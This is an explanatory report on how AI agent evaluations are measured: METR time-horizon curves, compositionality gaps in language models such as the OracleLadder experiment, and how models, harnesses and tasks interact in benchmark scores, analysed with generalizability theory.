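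Opus 4.5 is much further from the prediction. From METR's central estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for the 50% horizon, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times METR's estimate of 27 minutes. METR's announcement, reproduced in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for the 50% horizon. Even the lower end would imply an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, which is still above METR's estimate, though that estimate is also uncertain.

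METR later added tasks to its suite. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval of 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. It also reports that METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more. Newer models are too capable for even this suite to measure well, and since May 2026 METR has described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

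### How varied difficulty lowers the ratio

The ratio can be low even if the failure rate stays constant during each task. Suppose that at every task length, half the tasks are hard ones on which an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes, and half are easy ones on which it has a half-life of 20 hours. At 21 minutes, the agent completes 99% of the easy tasks and 62% of the hard ones, or 80% overall. At 1 hour 58 minutes, it completes 93% and 7%, or 50% overall. The ratio of the two lengths is 0.18, compared with 0.32 if all tasks had the same constant failure rate. It is lower because success falls quickly with length on the hard tasks but slowly on the easy ones.

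Ord pointed out this possibility in a footnote, and METR's data contain clear signs of it. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This split would be very unlikely if GPT-5 found all tasks of that length equally difficult. A reader of the Opus 4.5 announcement noted that the model completed about a quarter of the tasks lasting 2 to 4 hours but about half of those lasting 4 to 16. Many of the shorter tasks tested cybersecurity, so a task's subject may have mattered more than its length.

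### What curve fitting contributes

METR doesn't measure an 80% horizon directly. It fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results and finds the length at which the curve crosses 80%. The formula, from METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), is

success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / T50)^β)

where β is the steepness of the curve. It follows that T80 = T50 × (1/4)^(1/β), so the ratio of the two horizons depends only on the steepness. Ord's ratio of 0.32 corresponds to a steepness of about 1.2, and the figures for Opus 4.5 correspond to about 0.6.

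Rare failures on very short tasks can flatten the whole curve. The formula predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so even a few failures make a steep curve fit the data much worse. METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's data to show it passing every task under 15 minutes. Although this could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. METR had also been using a statistical penalty that made every curve too shallow. It removed the penalty in March 2026, after publishing the original-suite figures in the table.

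Errors in the recorded human times also flatten the curve. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. If a task recorded as taking ten minutes really takes forty, failing it makes a model look unreliable at short tasks. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise, observing the effect, and extrapolating backwards. Across four ways of fitting the curve, the corrected figures for Opus 4.6 give ratios between about 0.17 and 0.20. Timing errors could therefore explain much of the gap from Ord's prediction for this model, although METR considers the correction very uncertain.

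Analysts disagree on whether the published 80% horizons are too long or too short. Jonas Moss argued in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (February 2026) that they are about ten times too long because METR's curve ignores differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. A commenter on the post had also allowed for these differences, but his 80% horizons for recent models were twice METR's.

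### Whether the failure rate changes during a task

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the constant failure rate and concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, *k*, for how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls if *k* is lower. The estimates for AI models clustered around 0.6, and all were significantly below 1. For people, *k* was about 0.37.

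*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this does not follow. Any curve of METR's form with a steepness of 1 or less (a ratio of 0.25 or less) can come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate but differ in difficulty, or from tasks whose failure rates rise. The curve for Opus 4.5 fits either explanation, and measuring it more precisely would not show which is correct.

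Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. An agent might succeed on half of its runs at tasks of a certain length. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, two runs of the same task will both succeed half the time. If all the tasks are equally hard for it, both runs will succeed only a quarter of the time. Zhao uses how often runs agree to separate differences between tasks from changes within them.

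He found no clear evidence of a falling failure rate in any model. For the five leading models in METR's original data, the results pointed to a rising rate. On the enlarged suite, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. When he used only the tasks on which people had been timed, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise. The analysis assumes that repeated runs of the same task are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

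Zhao can read these results as changes within a task only by also assuming that a 30-minute task is like the first 30 minutes of a longer one. This assumption cannot be tested with METR's data because each task has only one length. A rising rate could mean that errors accumulate, or that tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people. Zhao recommends running agents repeatedly on the same task, cut off at different points.

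*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) comes closer to such an experiment. It varied task length within controlled families of tasks and collected 10,664 runs. Success fell as tasks got longer wherever the task was not trivial for the model. It fell at different speeds in three families of tasks, and the order of the families was nearly the same for every model. The speed depended on the kind of task almost as much as on the model, so a single failure rate per model would leave out much of what determines success.

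The choice of curve matters most to users who need a highly reliable agent. Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. From that figure, Ord's original model gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while METR's formula, with the steepness implied by the published figures, gives about seven seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

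## Models that pass every part and fail the whole

A language model may answer correctly that Elvis Presley recorded "Heartbreak Hotel" and that he was born in 1935, yet give the wrong year when asked for the birth year of the artist who recorded "Heartbreak Hotel". In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues named this failure the compositionality gap. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on two-step questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and the models regularly failed the combined question after answering both steps correctly.

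The gap is a fraction:

compositionality gap = (cases with every part right and the whole wrong) / (cases with every part right)

The software company's agent passes separate tests of finding and repairing on 72 of the 100 faults, but it repairs only 54 when it works from its own diagnoses. If those 54 are all among the 72, the agent fails the whole task on 18 of the 72 faults where it passed both parts, a gap of 25%. The calculation leaves out the other 28 faults because the agent failed at least one part on each, which could explain a failure on the whole task.

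### The gap in later models

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured the gap on 18 kinds of task. Each has the form *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *f* turns an input *x* into an intermediate result and *g* turns that result into the answer. In the song example, *f* gives the artist and *g* gives the artist's birth year. Other tasks included adding 100 to a number and doubling the result, and finding the opposite of an English word and translating it into Spanish. The model saw ten worked examples, then a new input.

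With Llama 3 3B, a small model from Meta, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. Khandelwal and Pavlick then compared more models on four of the tasks. Within the Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, with no improvement beyond 70 billion. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate work before they answer, had smaller gaps than ordinary models of the same generation. The gap was 31% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3, and 18% for the reasoning model o4-mini, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

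Some of this gap came from the wording of the test. The worked examples showed inputs and outputs but did not state the task, so a model had to work out that the pattern was "birth year of the artist". When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", a clear gap remained, but it shrank faster as models grew. Llama 3 70B came much closer to closing it. Evaluators who want to measure how well a model combines steps should therefore describe the whole task as clearly as the parts.

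### Two routes to the combined answer

A language model processes its input in a series of layers. Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens, which converts the model's internal state at each layer into the words it would produce if that layer were the last. They checked whether the intermediate result appeared in the layers before the last when Llama 3 3B got both steps and the combined answer right.

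On the Spanish task, the English opposite usually appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. On a task that went from a film to its director's birth year, the director's name almost never appeared, although the year was correct. Across all tasks, 82% of examples showed either a strong trace of the intermediate result or almost none. Khandelwal and Pavlick call the first kind of processing compositional and the second direct. Direct processing was more common on tasks where one fixed shift in the model's internal representation of words leads from the input to the answer.

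The route a model took to its answer had little to do with its accuracy. Across tasks, how strongly the intermediate result showed up in the logit lens explained only 22% of the variation in accuracy, and intermediate results also appeared in many cases where the model answered wrongly. The logit lens can miss information that the model stores in another form. But when Khandelwal and Pavlick copied internal states from one prompt into another, the copying affected the answer more where the lens had shown an intermediate result, which supports the distinction between routes.

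Because of the direct route, a test of naming directors may check a step that the model skips when it gives the birth year.

### The OracleLadder experiment

In the song example, a model could fail the combined question because it can't retrieve the artist and the year in a single pass. A stricter test gives the model the intermediate answers and checks whether it can finish. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, called OracleLadder, on 354 competition-style mathematics problems.

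A teacher model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read each problem with its solution and wrote a roadmap, a list of intermediate goals that each had a checkable answer. One problem is to find the law of motion of a point moving in a straight line with constant acceleration *a*. The first goal is to write the equation for the change in velocity, *dv*/*dt* = *a*. The second is to solve it for the velocity, *v* = *at* + *v*₀. The tested model must then derive the position from the velocity by itself.

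The researchers gave the tested model each intermediate goal as a separate problem. They also gave it the full problem with no help, with the roadmap, and with the roadmap plus the correct intermediate answers. The model had eight attempts at each goal and eight at the full problem in each condition, and at least one correct answer in eight counted as a success. A program graded every answer by checking whether it was mathematically equivalent to the reference answer.

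Three of the six models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B: the base model and two copies that the researchers had trained further, one with rewards only for correct final answers and the other with rewards for intermediate goals too. The other three were gpt-oss-20b, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1. For each model, the table covers the problems on which the model solved every intermediate goal, and sorts them by the least help the model needed to solve the whole problem.

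| Model | Every goal solved | No help | Roadmap | Roadmap and answers | Never solved | Never solved, as a share of all 354 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 306 | 70 | 42 | 23 | 171 | 48% |
| Trained on final answers | 296 | 88 | 44 | 9 | 155 | 44% |
| Trained on goals too | 314 | 88 | 40 | 19 | 167 | 47% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 306 | 141 | 33 | 14 | 118 | 33% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 268 | 38 | 38 | 21 | 171 | 48% |
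| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 264 | 108 | 25 | 6 | 125 | 35% |

Wang and colleagues call the share of problems in the "never solved" column the composition gap. This measure is stricter than the compositionality gap because it counts only problems the model fails even when given every intermediate answer. It is also a share of all problems, rather than of those where the model solved every part. Under the original formula, which counts only unaided attempts, the compositionality gap ranges from 54% for gpt-oss-20b to 86% for Llama.

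Training also reduced the composition gap only slightly. The two extra training runs raised Qwen's accuracy on a separate set of hard mathematics problems from 45% to 65% and 63%, but the number of problems in the gap fell only from 171 to 155 and 167.

### Controls and the code pilot

A roadmap makes the prompt longer and may simply encourage a model to work step by step. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues tried a roadmap from a different problem, general advice on breaking a problem down, and the correct roadmap with wrong intermediate answers. These are the results for the Qwen model that they had trained on intermediate goals:

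| What the model received | Problems solved, of 354 |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 96 |
| A roadmap from another problem | 78 |
| General advice | 96 |
| The correct roadmap | 123 |
| The correct roadmap with wrong answers | 119 |
| The correct roadmap with correct answers | 140 |

The roadmaps helped because they were specific to the problem. All six models solved significantly more problems with the correct roadmap than with no help, general advice or another problem's roadmap. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern on 38 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) that it had failed with its reasoning mode off. It solved 17 with the correct roadmap, 5 with general advice, 5 with another problem's roadmap and 2 with no help.

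The researchers also ran a pilot on ten programming problems, again with Qwen3-8B and its reasoning mode off. The intermediate goals were helper functions, small pieces of code that the final program calls. The share of attempts that passed rose from 6.5% with no help to 41.2% with a plan of the helper functions and 88.8% with the plan and working code for them. With the code supplied, the model solved all ten problems at least once, so none fell in the composition gap.

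In the pilot, unlike in the mathematics test, the researchers knew that the listed parts were enough, because they accepted a roadmap only if a complete program built from its helpers passed the tests. But only 10 of the 31 problems they tried yielded such a roadmap, and ready-made helpers may leave a model little to write. More help didn't always improve results. On one problem, the model passed seven of eight attempts with the plan alone but only two of eight with the finished helpers.

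### Whether the gap is a failure to combine

Wang and colleagues selected problems that showed a gap, so the 33% to 48% does not estimate how often models fail to combine steps in mathematics generally. They started with 2,000 candidates and kept the 1,024 for which the teacher produced a valid roadmap, then the 731 that Qwen3-8B-Base had failed in eight attempts while solving every intermediate goal at least once, and finally the 354 with at least two goals to test. They did not require the model to solve the goals of the AIME problems, and Qwen3-8B solved every goal on only one of those 38 problems. It also failed most of the others, but nearly always failed at least one of their goals, which would explain the failure.

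The selection does not affect the comparison between kinds of help, because each model attempted the same problems in every condition. The selection also used only one model, and the gap appeared in models from three other developers.

A model can also pass a part test without solving that part reliably. Suppose a model solves each of two goals one time in eight, and a part test counts as passed if any of eight attempts succeeds. The model will pass both part tests about 43% of the time, but it will get both goals right in the same unaided attempt only once in 64. Unreliable parts can therefore produce a compositionality gap even if the model combines results perfectly. They cannot explain a failure in the condition where the model is given the correct answers, because it no longer has to solve the goals.

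A low limit on answer length can also widen the gap, because a whole problem needs more working than one of its parts. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 141 of the 354 problems in at least one of the three conditions when answers were limited to 4,096 tokens, and 183 when the limit was 16,384 tokens, as in the results above.

Some of the failures were grading errors. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 review the problems in the gap, and it flagged 22% to 29% of each model's cases, such as a correct answer that the grading program couldn't read. Removing them left a gap of 24% to 37% of all problems. This correction is rough. Two of the authors had independently examined some of the same problems and attributed 20 to grading or reference errors, but GPT-5.5 flagged only 6 of those 20.

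The most important doubt is about the last step, which the researchers never tested alone because its answer is essentially the answer to the whole problem. In the motion example, the last step is to integrate the velocity, itself a calculus problem, so a model that fails there may be unable to integrate rather than unable to combine two results. The condition with correct answers comes close to testing the last step, but it can't distinguish between these explanations. Evaluators could try to tell them apart by giving the model a new problem that needs only the same last step, such as finding position from a different velocity formula. If the model solves the new problem but not the original, a failure to connect the steps becomes more likely.

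Roadmaps can also omit an earlier step. The two authors examined 100 problems that the Qwen model trained on intermediate goals had failed in every condition. They judged that 50 of the roadmaps lacked a necessary step, 26 cases had grading or reference errors, and 18 were genuine failures to combine the parts. Those 18 failures were not all stable, since the same model solved 11 of the problems in at least one condition on a fresh set of attempts.

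Wang and colleagues then gave those 18 problems, with all the intermediate answers, to gpt-oss-20b and the standard release of Qwen3-8B, and graded the results by hand. gpt-oss-20b solved all 18 at least once, and Qwen3-8B solved 16. One of Qwen's two failures was on a problem with wrong intermediate answers. The other is the clearest example of a model failing to combine correct parts. Qwen solved both intermediate goals in all eight attempts, but when given both correct answers, it still got the area of a figure wrong all eight times. gpt-oss-20b got it right in six of eight attempts.

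Whether a model has passed every part also depends on who wrote the parts. A second teacher model, Inkling, wrote new roadmaps for 39 of the problems, with an average of 7.0 testable goals instead of 2.2. gpt-oss-20b solved every goal on 35 of these problems under the old roadmaps, but on only 2 under the new ones. Twelve of the problems had been in its composition gap, and none stayed there. It still failed 11 of the 12 whole problems in every condition, but it now failed at least one part of each as well. The new goals may have exposed steps that the old ones hid, or they may have been harder to grade.

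The experiment is good evidence that a model can have every listed part and still fail the whole task. It doesn't show how often this happens because the model can't combine the parts, and all the models tested are older than the leading systems of 2026.

### Choosing the right step

A model can have the skills a task needs and still apply the wrong one. In OracleLadder, each model had 25 to 44 problems on which it solved every goal separately, failed the full problem without help, and succeeded when given the roadmap. On these problems, the model could do the steps but apparently hadn't found them or put them in order.

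*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with skills that a model had to learn from examples in its prompt. An asterisk before two words meant "replace each word with its opposite", and a hash sign after them meant "swap the words". With both symbols, "Rich Humble" should become "Proud Poor". The model had to infer what the symbols meant from a prompt that mixed examples of each simple task with a few of the combined one.

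For most of the 12 models, adding examples of the simple tasks to the prompt lowered accuracy on the combined task. Llama 13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5% when the number of examples of each simple task rose from 2 to 30. The models often did only one of the two operations, and they did the first one alone more often as the prompt included more examples of it. Adding examples of the combined task did improve accuracy.

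Showing the intermediate result in the combined examples did not solve the problem. Given "Grow Respect", one model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect" as its first step. It then only had to swap the words, but it applied both operations again and produced "Respect Grow". Liu, Xu and colleagues got better results by labelling every example with the step it belonged to and marking the missing steps with question marks. The labels showed which skill to use at each step, which the models had failed to work out. This method gave the highest accuracy for 10 of the 12 models.

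These tests used word puzzles and open models, many from 2023, and Liu, Xu and colleagues note that they did not test the most powerful models or complex tasks. Still, the result is a reason to run the part tests and the combined test in separate sessions. If the software agent still has thirty fault-locating exercises in its context, the agent may stop after locating the next fault.

### Carrying an error forward

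OracleLadder's control with wrong answers may understate the harm done by errors from earlier steps. The model in the table solved almost as many problems with the wrong answers (119) as with the roadmap alone (123). But those answers came from unrelated problems, so the model could probably often tell that they didn't fit, and plausible errors are harder to notice.

One of the 18 retested problems contained such an error by accident. The teacher had treated *x* = 1 as a point where a parabola crosses the axis, although the problem gave the curve a value of −1 there. Two later intermediate answers repeated the mistake. Qwen3-8B used the supplied answers and failed all eight attempts. gpt-oss-20b flagged the contradiction in several attempts, recalculated the result and was right in seven of eight.

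The two models might have looked equally good at this problem if they had received correct inputs. Tests that supply only correct results don't measure whether a model checks what it receives. The software evaluators could give the agent a plausible but wrong location for some faults and count how often it rejects the location before writing a repair.

### Combining skills in one pass

A model may fail to use skills together even when it has the right ones in the right order. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) describes experiments that supplied both the skills and their order. The researchers taught a model each skill as a soft prompt, a short block of learned numbers that goes before the input and leaves the model unchanged. One skill moved the first digit of a number to the end, so that 26647378 became 66473782. Another swapped neighbouring digits, turning that result into 66747328.

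When the researchers combined two soft prompts in one call, average accuracy was at most 7.6% in each of the seven setups. When they applied the two skills in separate calls, using the output of the first as the input to the second, accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%. Separate calls gave the model both an explicit intermediate result and more computation, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two mattered.

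The researchers then retrained each skill alongside specific soft prompts for the other skills. This raised median accuracy in one call to 98.0% and 95.3% on two small Qwen models. When they replaced the partner prompts with others they had trained separately for the same operations, the combined accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%, even though every replacement scored at least 90% alone. Two versions of a part can therefore pass the same test without being interchangeable in the whole.

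The models in these experiments had at most 7 billion parameters, and most agents receive their skills as text or code rather than as soft prompts. Text worked better in some cases. When the 7-billion-parameter model had written instructions for editing two different fields of a record, making both edits in one call scored within 10 percentage points of using two calls on 16 of 18 pairs of edits. But if the software company replaces the agent's search tool with one that scores the same when tested alone, it should still repeat the end-to-end test.

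### Solving the whole without a part

The reverse also occurs in the OracleLadder results, where every model solved some problems without help even though it failed at least one of their intermediate goals in all eight attempts. Subtracting the unaided successes in the table from each model's total gives the number of these problems.

| Model | Problems with a failed goal | Of these, solved with no help |
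|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48 | 6 |
| Trained on final answers | 58 | 18 |
| Trained on goals too | 40 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 48 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 90 | 35 |

If a model really can't reach an intermediate goal but still solves the problem, the goal wasn't necessary. The model may have used another method, or gone directly to the answer, as Llama 3 3B did with the directors' birth years. An evaluator who inferred from the failed goals that DeepSeek-V3.1 couldn't solve those 90 problems would have been wrong about 35 of them.

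Some of these cases aren't real detours. The grading program may have rejected a correct intermediate answer, the model may have missed a goal eight times by bad luck, or it may have guessed the final answer. The written solutions sometimes show which explanation is right, but the counts alone can't.

The software evaluators can make the same check by listing every fault that the agent repaired in the end-to-end test but had failed to find in the separate test. If the agent repaired those faults by restoring an older version of the program, it bypassed the search. If it named the right lines, the separate test underestimated its ability to find faults, and the evaluators should correct that test before relying on its failures.

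## When the model, harness, simulated user and grader affect one another

Suppose the software company plans to change both its agent's model and its harness. The new model adds 10 points to the repair score in the old harness, and the new harness adds 5 points with the old model. The company can expect both changes together to add 15 points only if the new harness helps both models equally. The same question arises for simulated users and graders, which evaluators check separately and then use together.

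### Splitting a score into effects

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write an agent's score as a sum:

score = overall mean + model effect + harness effect + model–harness interaction + run-to-run variation

The overall mean is the average score over every model, harness and run. A model's effect is how far its average over all the harnesses lies above or below the overall mean, and a harness's effect is defined the same way, averaging over all the models. Adding these three terms gives the score a pairing would have if each harness moved every model's score by the same amount. The interaction is the pairing's actual average minus that score. Run-to-run variation is how far a single run's score falls from its pairing's average. To estimate every term, evaluators need to run every model in every harness (a crossed design) more than once.

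*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) quotes scores from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results. Each score below is the percentage of software faults an agent repaired on SWE-bench Verified Mini, which has 50 tasks.

| Model | SWE-Agent harness | HAL Generalist harness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68 | 34 | 51 |
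| GPT-5 Medium | 46 | 12 | 29 |
| Average | 57 | 23 | 40 |

The overall mean is 40. The model effects are +11 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and −11 for GPT-5 Medium, and the harness effects are +17 for SWE-Agent and −17 for the other harness. Adding the mean and the two effects gives the actual score in all four cases. For Sonnet in SWE-Agent, for example, 40 + 11 + 17 = 68. Both models score 34 points higher in SWE-Agent than in the other harness, so the table shows a large harness effect and no interaction between model and harness.

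A third model, o4-mini, loses nearly 48 points. Someone who had tested it only in SWE-Agent and subtracted 34 would have overestimated its score in the other harness by about 14 points. Including o4-mini raises the average loss to about 39 points, which gives Sonnet and GPT-5 small interaction terms too, even though their scores haven't changed, because an interaction is measured relative to the other models and harnesses in the comparison. It also depends on whether losses are measured in points or proportions. Sonnet and GPT-5 lost the same number of points, but Sonnet lost half of its successes and GPT-5 lost about three-quarters.

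The o4-mini figure is less certain than the other two. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) counts 24 models but only 26 model–harness pairings in the leaderboard's data for this benchmark, so only two models in that data can have run in both harnesses. Zhang and colleagues list three. Hardy and colleagues treat each reasoning setting as a separate model, so the o4-mini comparison may use a different setting in each harness. The leaderboard also has few repeated runs, which makes it hard to tell an interaction from run-to-run variation.

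### Studies that cross models with harnesses

Several studies from 2026 used a crossed design. Zhang and colleagues ran theirs on software faults, as did Liu and Han (2026) in *What Does a Harness Buy?*. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) used general-assistant questions that require browsing the web or reading files. The tasks in MedicalHarness include calculating clinical risk scores and finding a dose in a long patient history.

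| Study | Models | Harnesses | Tasks | Runs per pairing | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 | 3 | 100 | 2 | Scores varied 7.8 times as much between harnesses as between models |
| Starace | 5 | 3 | 139 | 3 | Changing the harness moved one model's accuracy by up to 28 points |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 | 5 | 107 | 3 | The harness and its interaction with the model explained about a quarter of the variance |
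| Liu and Han | 7 | 3 | 45, plus up to 445 for four models | 1 to 3 | No harness led consistently across models |

Zhang and colleagues argue that, for long tasks and models of similar ability, the harness often matters more than the model. Their own experiment used three models that were almost tied on a coding leaderboard. The minimal harness had no way to retry a failed step, while the full one checked the agent's work and could return to an earlier state. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

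| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

A different model scores highest in each harness. Zhang and colleagues compared each pair of models across each pair of harnesses and found that the order reversed in six of nine cases. But two of the six reversals depend on Kimi K2.6 leading GPT-5.4 by half a point in the improved harness, or one attempt in 200. The harness accounts for about 88% of the variance in the nine average scores, the model for 3%, and the interaction between them for most of the rest. Zhang and colleagues chose similar models and very different harnesses, which made a result like this likely, and they do not claim that their ratio of 7.8 holds elsewhere.

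Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark that Liu and Han discuss, gave the opposite result. Scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model, and 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness. Part of the difference arises because the range of twelve scores tends to be wider than the range of five. Most of these scores also come from single runs.

### Comparing a change of harness with a rerun

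Liu and Han measured how much results vary between runs of the same setup. They used three finished products as harnesses, namely Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a rerun with the same model and harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks. Changing the harness also changed the outcome of 13%, and changing the model changed the outcome of 26%.

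Many of these changes cancel out in the total score, but a single run can still be misleading. In Liu and Han's first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set of 445 tasks, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

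These reruns allow a rough check of the earlier results. If outcomes on the leaderboard's 50 tasks changed at the same 13% rate, two models' losses would differ by chance with a standard deviation of about 7 points. The extra 14 points for o4-mini would then suggest an interaction but not establish one. Rerun noise as large as Liu and Han found on their two sets of tasks would by itself produce about 40% to 80% of the interaction Zhang and colleagues measured.

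Liu and Han found interactions between particular models and harnesses. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses. The likely cause is a limit on response length. Claude Code prompts the model to continue when it hits the limit, but OpenCode does not, and 33 of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended at the limit failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit and reran the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. This fits the explanation but could be chance (p = 0.076). An evaluator who had tested OpenCode only with models that write shorter responses would have missed the problem.

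With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode instead beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. On the larger set, the gap between OpenCode and each of the other harnesses varied significantly between models (p = 0.002 and p < 0.001). The gap between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent did not vary quite significantly (p = 0.06), and it averaged only 0.2 points over four models.

Starace found that the effect of the harness varied significantly by model. Before collecting data, he had predicted that it would shrink as models became more capable, but Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model he tested, had the largest gap on the harder questions. That gap is 28 points if runs interrupted by a software defect are excluded and 14 if they count as failures. One harness had a web browser, while the other two had web search and a text editor, so some of the difference may come from the tools.

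In the medical study by Wang and colleagues, Gemma4-26B answered 49% of the questions about patient histories correctly in one harness and 77% in another. Across the study, the harnesses usually differed more in how often agents produced an answer than in how accurate agents were on the questions they answered in every harness. A harness that lets an agent stop before writing its answer can therefore make a model look less knowledgeable than it is.

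### Harness components alone and combined

A harness is made of parts. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with mini-SWE-agent, which gives a model a command line and little else. They added one component at a time, then tested all the components together. They used the 200 tasks of ProgramBench, which require an agent to write a whole program that behaves like an existing one. With mini-SWE-agent alone, Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.88 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.14. The table shows the changes from these scores in points.

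| Addition | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading, editing and finding files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Helper agents designed for this kind of task | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Compression of the agent's history | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All components together | +7.37 | +6.21 |

Planning and a library of written instructions brought smaller gains, and general-purpose helper agents lowered scores. Compression cut prompt tokens by more than half, but Hu and colleagues think it removed requirements the agent needed later.

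For Qwen3.7-Max, the two gains in the table add up to 10.5 points, more than the full harness achieved. Hu and colleagues conclude that the components are not independent, but the shortfall alone doesn't show this, because the full harness also contains the components that lowered the score when used alone. Removing one component at a time from the full harness would be a better test. If removing compression raised the score by about 5 points, compression would have the same effect alone and in combination. If the score barely moved, another component might be making up for the information lost to compression.

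A harness's benefit also depends on the tasks. With Qwen3.7-Max, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 8.8 points on ProgramBench, but by only 2.7 on a sample of 300 repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro. On the repair tasks, OpenCode's advantage shrank as Qwen models became more capable, from about 6 points with the weakest. On ProgramBench, only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode. A company extrapolating from the repair tasks would have wrongly predicted that OpenCode's advantage in writing whole programs would shrink as models improved.

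### Generalizability theory

Evaluators who know how much models, tasks and harnesses interact can predict how reliable a different test design would be. They can do this with generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. The evaluator first decides what to compare, such as models or complete systems. True differences between them are the signal, and any variation that could change the comparison is noise. Reliability is the share of the variance that comes from the signal, as it is for subscores.

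For ranking models on one benchmark, Hardy and colleagues use

reliability = *M* / (*M* + *MT*/*t* + *MH*/*h* + *R*/(*t* × *h*))

Here *M* is the variance between models, *MT* is the model–task interaction, *MH* is the model–harness interaction and *R* is the remaining variation. The design has *t* tasks and *h* harnesses. The formula leaves out any harness effect that raises every model's score equally, because it doesn't change the ranking.

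As an invented example, let *M* = 4, *MT* = 20, *MH* = 2 and *R* = 30. With 50 tasks and two harnesses, the reliability is

4 / (4 + 0.4 + 1 + 0.3) = 0.70

An unlimited number of tasks would remove the 0.4 and the 0.3 but not the 1, so reliability could not rise above 0.80. Using four harnesses with the original 50 tasks would already bring it to 0.79. More tasks average out the effects of particular tasks, but not the advantages that particular harnesses give to particular models.

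If the company wants to rank complete systems, each a model with its harness, then differences between harnesses and their interactions with models are part of what it wants to measure. The same runs can therefore be reliable evidence for one ranking and poor evidence for another.

Hardy and colleagues applied the method to 30,859 agent runs, nearly all from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Within each benchmark, rankings of complete systems had a reliability between 0.94 and 0.99, while the reliability of rankings of the underlying models ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. They also estimated how closely two harnesses would agree on the order of the models, where 1 is perfect agreement. The estimate was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests scientific programming, and 0.15 on the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web.

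Adding similar tasks, even without limit, would raise the reliability of any benchmark's model ranking by at most about 0.10. Online-Mind2Web already has 300 tasks, and adding more would raise its reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. Only CORE-Bench Hard and SciCode could reach a reliability above 0.75 with more tasks.

When the aim was to rank models across different kinds of work, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Hardy and colleagues calculate that 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 to run the full set. Their estimates of the models' abilities also matched the order of models on four outside benchmarks better than a simple average of scores did, although three of those comparisons involved only six or seven models.

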